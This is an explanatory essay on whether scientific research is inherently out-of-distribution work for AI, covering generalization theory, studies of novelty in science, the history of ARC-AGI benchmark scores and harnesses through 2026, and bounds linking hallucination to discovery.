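# Whether research and novel problem-solving are inherently out-of-distribution work for AI

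## The claim, and what "out of distribution" means

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large body of text and then from further training on tasks its developers choose. These systems do best on inputs that resemble their training examples and often do worse on inputs that differ from them, which researchers call "out of distribution", or OOD. Scientific research looks like an extreme case, since nobody knows a project's result when it begins, so no training example can contain it. Some researchers conclude that AI systems will remain assistants in science because discovery lies outside anything they could have learned.

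The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The novelty premise: frontier science, strategy and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) require going beyond anything in a model's training.
2. The failure premise: AI systems fail when they go beyond their training, and they go on failing even as they improve in other ways.
3. The conclusion: AI autonomy in these fields has a ceiling. Autonomy means how much of a piece of work, from choosing the problem to accepting the result, a system does without a person.

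Call this the ceiling argument. Its best-known proponents come to it from different sides, and few of them spell out every step.

### Who holds the premises

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, gave an influential version of the failure premise, describing AI systems as "unable to make sense of situations that deviate slightly from their training data". He also ranked systems by how far from past experience they could still work. Local generalization means coping with new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalization covers a whole domain, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before.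 Chollet placed the machine learning of his day at the local level and wrote that living creatures were the only example of extreme generalization "at this time". He designed the ARC puzzles to measure the difference. The qualification "at this time" matters because the ceiling argument requires the failure to last, which is more than Chollet claimed in 2019.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar argument since the 1990s. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) reports Marcus's view that neural networks need very large training sets and generalize far less well than people do. Bonnasse-Gahot also lists a 1998 paper by Marcus among the early evidence that networks do badly beyond their training data.

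Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, supplies the novelty premise. In March 2025, when LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Alex Kantrowitz, the host of the Big Technology Podcast, asked him why generative AI had taken in the world's knowledge but made no scientific discoveries. A published summary of the interview, Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), attributes to LeCun the view that language models retrieve what they have absorbed and cannot learn to ask the new questions that discovery requires. If that summary is faithful, LeCun's claim is about what language models can ever do, not just what they could do in 2025. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a related case about business strategy.

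In early 2025 Cole Wyeth stated the conclusion bluntly on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, tested the claim by asking the forum's readers whether they could name an insight from a language model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and seemed absent from the training data. Wyeth predicted that nobody could. In his view, models can solve unseen problems by standard methods but cannot do novel research.

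Demski thought a positive answer was plausible, for two reasons. The first was a rumour, which he asked others to confirm, about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. In the story, a language model suggested a cause and a change to the setup that solved the problem, and the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. The second was an experiment in which researchers further trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris, although none of those training examples said so. Demski conceded that the experiment was artificial, since people already knew the answer. It still shows that a model can infer a fact from scattered evidence, not only retrieve it.

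When readers asked Wyeth what would count against him, he said a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. He also said the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These standards differ because someone can prove an open conjecture without introducing a new concept. The difference matters because of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

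The ceiling argument has the same ambiguity. Its conclusion follows only if "beyond the training" means the same thing in both premises. Research goes beyond training in that its results are new, and AI systems do fail on some inputs that are unlike anything in their training. Whether research consists of such inputs is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "distribution" means.

### Distributions, and the trouble with "novel"

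A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appeared. Formally, the training examples are drawn from a probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y. A test is in distribution when its examples are new draws from the same P, and out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution.

The training and deployment distributions can differ in more than one way. If a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used at night, its inputs look different, but a picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog". If a tax program trained on last year's law is used after the law changes, the incomes are familiar but the rule for taxing them is different. Both situations are called "OOD", but predicting whether a system will succeed requires knowing what changed, so the label is useful only with a description of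 the difference.

Multiplication shows how much hangs on this. There are about 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, and therefore about 10^40 ordered pairs of them. Suppose that a training corpus held 10^15 words and that every one of those words was a worked product of two such numbers. The corpus would still cover only one pair in 10^25. Almost any 20-digit multiplication that a person types in is therefore one that no model has seen. Yet nobody would call the product a discovery, because the rule for getting it is in every school textbook. As a pair of numbers the input is new. As an application of long multiplication it is routine. A system that had only memorised products would find nearly every such question beyond it, while a system that had learned the rule would find nearly none of them so. (If its training had stopped at 10-digit numbers, the 20-digit ones would be OOD in length, and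 whether it coped would be a fair test of how well it had learned the rule.)

Whether something is novel also depends on who has seen it before. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, where a system handles situations it has not encountered, from developer-aware generalization, where its developers have not encountered them either. An engineer who knows what a test contains can build the solution into the program, which will then pass without any developer-aware generalization. Research has a stricter requirement than either, because its results should be new to everyone.

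To be worth testing, the ceiling argument needs a definition of "out of distribution" that someone can apply to a problem before seeing how the model does on it. If the label is applied afterwards, an observer can explain any failure by saying the model strayed outside its distribution, and any success by saying the problem was closer to the training data than it looked. No result could then count against the argument, and it couldn't predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

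### Extrapolation in high dimensions

Geometry seems to offer such a notion. A data point with d measurements is a point in d-dimensional space, so a greyscale image with 784 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all of them and has no dents. On a common definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of its training examples and extrapolates when the input falls outside. One could then restate the failure premise exactly, as the claim that AI systems interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

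Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this does not work. A point lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training example. With two or three coordinates, often no such sum exists. With hundreds, there are so many ways to choose the weights that one almost always does. The paper uses a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball with d coordinates. If the number of examples stays below 2^(d/2)/d, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as d grows. For d = 100, that bound is about 11 trillion examples. An image in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has 150,528 coordinates, and the training set has about a million images.

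Networks turn an image's pixels into a shorter list of numbers that captures what the image shows, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether interpolation happens there. They took a trained network that turns each image into 512 numbers, kept a random selection of those numbers, and counted how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers kept, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

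In high dimensions, nearly every new input is an extrapolation, meaning that it falls outside the convex hull of the training data. This includes images that classifiers label more accurately than people do, so extrapolation is far too weak a test of novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes in an appendix that data with many underlying dimensions require extrapolation even when the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. LeCun's position is consistent, because a model can extrapolate in this geometric sense without ever having an idea.

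The geometric result does not settle what networks do. Bonnasse-Gahot replied that the 128 numbers in the last layer of a typical small classifier are mostly redundant. He compressed them with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, and found that 8 numbers, sometimes only 4, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned against reading too much into compressed pictures of data. They applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the flattened pictures no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot partly answered the warning by checking that the classifier still worked after compression.

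More usefully, he found that accuracy was related to how close an image lay to training examples, and that this relation was stronger in the better networks. Whether the image fell inside the hull had no clear relation to accuracy. He concluded that good networks succeed by arranging their data so that new cases land near old ones. His networks were small and sorted handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result is weak evidence about language models. If it carries over, the failure premise becomes a matter of degree, because performance falls with distance from familiar examples, and that distance depends on how the system represents them. This decline does not by itself imply a limit on what AI can do. To derive one, someone would have to show that research lies far from familiar examples and that better representations will not bring it closer.

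### New answers, new methods, new concepts

How far out of distribution research is depends on what is new in it. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an established style of thinking, which Boden called a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space, so people can think things that the old rules excluded. One of her examples is August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which he proposed when chemists treated carbon molecules as chains with two ends.

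In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a similar distinction about the work of whole scientific communities. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a body of theory and model solutions that they use to judge which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Kuhn thought that most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within a paradigm. In revolutionary science, researchers replace the paradigm after too many results have failed to fit it. Key terms then change meaning, as "mass" did between Newton and Einstein.

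When judging AI systems, it helps to classify new work by what it produces. A new answer is an unseen result reached by known means, a new method is an unseen way of reaching results, and a new concept is an idea that the existing vocabulary cannot express. In Boden's terms, new answers come largely from exploration, many new methods come from combination (a technique from one field turns out to work in another), and new concepts require transformation. This correspondence is approximate, because a hard enough search for an answer can force someone to invent a method along the way. Kuhn's normal science includes new answers and most new methods.

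The strength of the ceiling argument varies greatly across these levels. At the level of answers, the novelty premise is true of everything, including multiplication, and the failure premise is plainly false. At the level of concepts, the novelty premise applies fully, because an idea that cannot be expressed in the existing vocabulary cannot be in a corpus written in that vocabulary. Success by an AI system at this level would be a real surprise.

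*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary published by the American research institute RAND, grants that AI had already made large advances in applied science, with the protein-structure program AlphaFold as the best-known case, but classes these as computations on well-understood problems. It argues that a more conclusive sign of understanding would be a new idea that other people can build on once it is explained in words, as they did with natural selection and the curvature of spacetime. As of June 2025, the commentator had found no language model that had produced such an idea.

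### Human research as a test of "inherently"

If research is *inherently* out-of-distribution work, that is true for people as well as for AI, so human researchers are a fair test of the claim. No physicist's education contains the discoveries she will go on to make, yet physicists still make discoveries, so going beyond one's training can't defeat every learner. Either people have an ability to go far beyond their experience that AI systems lack, as Chollet held in 2019, or much research is closer to what researchers already knew than the word "frontier" suggests. Both could be partly true, and the second can be measured.

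Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured how unusual the combinations of earlier work were in 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They treated each paper's reference list as a record of the work it combined. For each pair of journals in a list, they counted how often papers published that year cited the two together. They then shuffled the citations among papers at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper fixed, to estimate how often the pair would appear by chance. The pair's z-score is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation of the expected count. Conventional pairings have high scores, and unusual ones have scores below zero. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

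Two numbers summarize each paper's spread of scores. The median shows how conventional the bulk of a paper's sources are, and the 10th percentile shows whether its more unusual pairings are really unusual. Papers were overwhelmingly conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. Even at the 10th percentile, just 41% of papers fell below zero.

Uzzi et al. counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. Papers with a very conventional core and some unusual pairings met this standard 9.11% of the time, compared with 5.82% for papers with a conventional core and no unusual pairings, 5.33% for papers with unusual pairings and a less conventional core, and 2.05% for papers with neither feature. Only 6.7% of papers combined a very conventional core with unusual pairings. Teams of three or more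 were 37.7% more likely than single authors to include unusual pairings while keeping the conventional core.

Later work found similar results. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) used tens of millions of papers and patents to study combinations of keywords as well as of journals. Combinations that its model rated as unlikely predicted a place in the top 10% by citations. A review, *Change of perspective*, reports a study by Wang and others in which papers with many first-ever journal pairings were more than three times as likely to end up in the top 1%, given enough time. *Is novel research worth doing?* notes that the journal-pair measure agrees with qualitative judgements of how novel research is, which helps answer doubts about whether journal pairs reveal much about ideas.

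On this evidence, most human research, including most of the research that other scientists value, combines known material with a small unusual addition. The known material is in the literature, which language models are trained on. If the novelty premise means that researchers leave earlier work behind, it is therefore false of research in general.

A serious objection is that the most important advances do not recombine known ideas. Kuhn's revolutions are supposed to be of this kind. The software writer Jon Udell granted in August 2024 that most creative acts recombine known ideas and that language models help with these, but he did not expect the models to produce the few ideas that are genuinely new. The citation studies cannot refute this, because they define the top one in twenty papers as highly cited, and far fewer papers than that start a paradigm. A reference list also doesn't show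 what an author did with the sources. Uzzi et al. note that Newton presented the *Principia* in the accepted geometry of his time, although his new calculus had helped him reach the results, and that Darwin opened the *Origin of Species* with the familiar breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. Both books would look rather conventional by their references.

But those books are a problem for the objection too, because their new concepts were made from old ingredients. Darwin took the struggle for existence from Malthus's work on population and combined it with what breeders already knew about selection. Einstein found the mathematics of curved space already worked out by Riemann. As with the 20-digit product, whether one calls the result a recombination or a transformation depends on how finely one describes the ingredients. The objection still leaves the ceiling argument a small and very valuable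 class of work in which the new concept is the achievement. But it does not show that such work draws on nothing a model could have learned, and human researchers rarely do such work either.

### Checkers, search and four questions

A system that fails at a research problem on nearly every attempt may still solve it through search, which means producing many candidate answers and keeping those that a checker accepts. A checker is anything that distinguishes right results from wrong ones, such as a proof assistant, a test program, an experiment or an expert. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. If a reliable automatic checker is available, the failed attempts use only computing time. Otherwise, somebody has to find about 5 good answers among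 4,995 bad ones, and the system has saved that person little work. In a field with a good checker, the failure premise can therefore be true of each attempt while the conclusion about autonomy is false.

In a commentary, RAND expected pure mathematics to be the easiest field for AI discovery, partly because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. It still predicted that people would go on disputing such discoveries for years. Chaining a few known facts into a new and correct one is not hard, RAND argued, but finding an interesting one is, and researchers judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. It also becomes hard to say who deserves the credit once scientists pass ideas back and forth with a model.

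The replies to Demski bear this out, and they suggest what one has to know about a case before arguing over it.

A result can be new in its answer, its method or its concepts. One reader cited FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) of record size in eight dimensions. That is a new answer, but it doesn't address the demand for new concepts.

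The examples differ in how the system's answer was checked. A program can test a cap set in moments. In another example, an immunologist was enthusiastic about a model's treatment idea, which is a much weaker check, as readers pointed out.

In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, language models proposed a conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it. Wyeth said this shifted his view slightly but did not convince him, partly because Ghrist, Gould and Lopez seemed to have proved the result first and the result might not have been new. Another reader argued that human insight also consists largely of thinking up half-baked ideas and discarding most of them, and that credit for the paper should be shared.

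Researchers picked the good proof in that paper out of a great many bad ones. Similarly, FunSearch's model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them built the record-sized set.

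## Puzzles built to be unfamiliar: the ARC-AGI tests

A success that took millions of attempts, like FunSearch's, is weak evidence for or against the failure premise. Testing the premise requires problems that nobody has prepared the system for and a limit on the number of attempts. François Chollet and his colleagues have built three generations of such tests since 2019. AI systems failed badly at each one when it appeared but later stopped failing.

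### Why the tasks must be new to everyone

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or enough knowledge built in by hand. A program can reach any level of skill at chess this way and still be unable to learn anything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a program's skill may only show that its programmers were good at learning.

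Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formula is roughly the difficulty of generalizing to a task, divided by the sum of the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and the experience it needs, averaged over many tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this, but accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of it. This weaker claim is enough for testing the failure premise.

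A test of intelligence in this sense must use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. The tasks should also require only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist, so that education gives nobody an advantage.

### A grid task and a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) use the same format. The solver sees usually two to five pairs of coloured grids. A single unstated rule, which may have several parts, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, cell by cell.

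*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a task whose input grid contains coloured objects and a framed rectangle with holes in it. By comparing the examples, a solver can work out how to answer for a new grid, which is to crop it to the frame, rescale the objects and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. Only the combination of these ordinary steps is new. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed just one step, such as letting objects fall.

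Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. People solved the average task in 75% of attempts and took 2.7 minutes per task on average. Participants' mathematical background, programming skill and puzzle experience had no clear relation to how well they did.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games called environments. The foundation tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The foundation doesn't explain what the shapes are, what the controls do or what counts as winning.

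In the game labelled s5i5, for example, the screen contains coloured mechanisms that can grow, shrink and rotate, and certain cells control them. The player has to click on things, compare the screen before and after, and work out that one cell lengthens one mechanism while another shortens a different one. The player must also discover which arrangement ends the level and make the changes in the right order. During this game, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote down a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. Every game opens with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

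The score depends on how many actions the solver needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap so that one very short solution cannot dominate the total. Taking twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize ends a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and it checked that a million random moves would not finish any level after the first. Trial and error therefore scores close to zero. There is no limit on how long a model may think between moves.

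Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. ARC Prize's claim that humans solve 100% of the environments refers to this threshold. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### How long the failures lasted

For its first five years, ARC-AGI-1 strongly supported the failure premise. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score stayed around 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used about $20,000 of computing per task. o3 reasoned at length before answering, as its predecessor o1 did but earlier language models did not. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models without such reasoning still did poorly on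 ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So the premise was right about models without this reasoning, but developers overcame the failure by building models with it.

In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as too low to be meaningful. The winner of that year's ARC Prize competition reached 24% with a small model. By July 24, 2026, about 16 months after the test's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

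Scores on the third test rose faster still. The best score at its launch was 0.37%, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later changed it to a more typical successful player, and the April version of its paper gives the best launch score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Later scores included 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

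### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published the 62.7% score and a score of 99.9% on the same day, for the same model on the same hidden games. The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a task.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to choose what to carry forward in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. There, Astra could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and when a game grew long, the earlier part was condensed, which is called compaction.

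OpenAI had criticized the older set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a similar effect.

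The choice of harness outweighed the model's reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness. The model should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game.

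TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra's adapter does not give the model unfair help by Chollet's standard, because it supplies memory and no knowledge of the games. Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An experiment with a harness from Duke University shows why he makes this distinction. Its designers had seen a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the designers' strategies had not carried over.

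The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, since they all face the same conditions. The 99.9% figure is more informative about the failure premise, because the people ARC Prize tested could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Someone who forgot that after every move would struggle even with a familiar game.

In its adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected an AI that could finish these games to still need many more actions than people, because it would explore less intelligently. Astra was far more expensive than a person, though. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

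### Did the models adapt, or did the puzzles become familiar?

These scores may mean that the models can now adapt to unfamiliar problems, or that developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that the test puzzles were no longer unfamiliar.

ARC Prize believes that the second happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has trained on, even if nobody outside ARC Prize has seen the hidden puzzle.

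ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. It had evidently learned from ARC data, though we can't tell from this how much of its score came from doing so.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent a repeat. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, with little overlap in mechanics between the two sets. To check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

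Even so, developers could study the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also reports results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of different puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that genre of game.

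Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, because Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by a smaller amount.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Memorized solutions cannot account for Astra's result unless the hidden games leaked, which ARC Prize considers a small risk for the set it uses to test commercial models. To finish a new game in fewer moves than most people, a model has to work out the game's rules while playing. But a model that has practised on thousands of grid games would know how such games usually work and what to try first. The hidden games are out of distribution in their mechanics compared with the public ones, but only the developers can check whether they are also out of distribution compared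 with the models' training data.

ARC Prize reserves a second set of 55 hidden games, which it guards more closely, for its yearly competition. It will announce the 2026 results on December 4. Entrants work under tight limits on computing power, so the competition will not settle the question for the largest models.

Either explanation weakens the failure premise. If the models adapted, the premise is false for puzzles of this kind. If training made the puzzles familiar, the failures lasted only until developers had a reason to train for them. The ceiling argument would then hold only in fields where developers cannot produce practice problems and check the answers. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize similarly argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers. It still considered machines that produce "paradigm-shifting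 innovation" to be well out of reach.

### How a puzzle differs from a research problem

Before the scores rose, Chollet said any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. The post said the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent how open-ended the real world is. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

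Like a researcher, a solver of these games has to explore, form hypotheses and decide what to aim for. But the answers it finds are new only to the solver, because the designer already knows the rules. No game requires a new concept, since every one is built from Core Knowledge. The nearest thing to a new method was the compact notation that Astra made up to track objects and plans. ARC Prize describes it as shorthand and not a full programming language.

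The player also knows when a solution works, because the level ends. And people have already done some of the hardest parts of research by choosing the problem, making sure it had a solution, and confirming that someone without training could find it in under half an hour. By contrast, a mathematician working on an open conjecture does not know whether it is true, or whether anyone alive could prove it.

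## Tests that ask a model for later discoveries

Researchers can test a model on real discoveries by training it on what people knew up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and then asking it for something people found later. The testers already know the right answer, so they can check the model's response against it.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before a cutoff date over a century in the past, to see whether it could come up with general relativity. Either test loses its value if later knowledge gets into the training data, a problem researchers call leakage.

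Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, worked out how often a model should produce true statements it has never seen, then tested the theory on new materials and DNA sequences. They developed the theory from an earlier result about falsehoods.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A language model hallucinates when it states a falsehood as fact. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate one can estimate from its training data.

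A monofact is a fact that appears in only one document in a training set. If a set has 1,000 documents, each stating one fact, and 200 of them state a fact found in no other, the monofact rate, written μ, is 200/1,000 = 0.20. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, uses this rate to predict that about a fifth of future documents will state a fact that is not in the set. The total probability of these unseen true facts is the missing mass.

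*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. To check a language model's calibration, one groups statements it produces with about the same probability and compares that probability with how often those statements occur, on average, in true documents. The calibration error, CE, is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for the two to agree.

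A well-calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its output to statements that it has never seen. Whether those statements are true depends on the assumptions in the proof:

- Each document states one fact.
- The training documents contain no falsehoods.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is as likely to be true as any other.

Strangers' telephone numbers come close to meeting the last two conditions. A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, only one is right, and knowing other people's numbers hardly helps in guessing it. Under these assumptions nearly all unseen statements are false, so the hallucination rate is at least μ − CE, minus small terms that shrink as the data grow and as the ratio of falsehoods to truths rises. With μ = 0.20 and CE = 0.02, this lower bound is about 18%.

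Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody can prove a much higher minimum. They described a crude program that memorizes its training facts and mixes in random unseen statements. The program stays calibrated and hallucinates at a rate close to μ. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theorem implies both that some hallucination is unavoidable and that its rate is roughly the missing mass. The rate matters more here, because discoveries have to come from the same missing mass.

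Under these assumptions, though, there are almost no discoveries to make, where a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. The probability that a model produces one is the sum, over all unseen statements, of the probability the model gives the statement times the chance that the statement is true. This sum cannot exceed the highest chance that any unseen statement is true. The assumptions make that chance the same for every unseen statement, about e^(−m), where m measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber truths. If m is 20, the model's chance of producing a discovery is at most about two in a billion.

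This is the failure premise stated as a theorem, and it applies to any method of learning, including human learning. But it holds only where known facts carry no information about unknown ones, which is the case for telephone numbers but not for most of science.

### A frontier of plausible statements

A chemist who knows a compound of sodium can guess that potassium forms a similar one, because the two metals behave alike. The guess may be wrong, but it is far more likely to be right than a random formula. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore changed the last assumption. They divided all possible statements into three bands. The first contains statements that the training data include or already settle. The second, the "frontier", contains plausible candidates, each true with a probability between α and β given the training data. The third, the arbitrary band, contains everything else, and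 it keeps the old assumption that nearly every statement is false.

Suppose that a model gives the frontier a total probability F. Then the expected probability that it produces a discovery lies between αF and βF. If the model is calibrated, F cannot be much larger than the missing mass, so it is at most about μ + CE. In the other direction, the model gives at least about μ − CE to unseen statements, and loses a fraction ρ of that to the arbitrary band. Leaving out the small sampling terms, this gives two bounds on the probability of a discovery each time the model produces a statement:

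- Ceiling: β(μ + CE)
- Floor: α(1 − ρ)(μ − CE)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Monofact rate: facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents | 0.20 |
| CE | Calibration error | 0.02 |
| α | Lowest probability that a frontier statement is true | 0.1 |
| β | Highest probability that a frontier statement is true | 0.5 |
| ρ | Share of the model's unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band | 0.6 |

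With these values the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 and the floor is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.0072. Somewhere between 7 and 110 of every 1,000 statements should be discoveries. (The proofs also require that the groups used for judging calibration never mix frontier statements with statements from the training set.)

In this example, the model produces falsehoods along with discoveries. A frontier statement is false with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so the model produces between one and nine frontier falsehoods per discovery. Of 100 unseen statements, 40 are on the frontier, and between 4 and 20 of those are true. The other 60 are in the arbitrary band and are almost all false. Counting both groups, the model produces between 4 and 24 falsehoods per discovery.

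A field where β is close to 1 has better odds, but its frontier consists of safe, incremental claims. A low α means bolder guesses and more errors. This trade-off applies to any learner working from the same evidence, as in the original theorem. Uzunoglu and colleagues give the example of Isaac Newton, who also spent much effort on alchemy and on searching the Bible for hidden prophecies.

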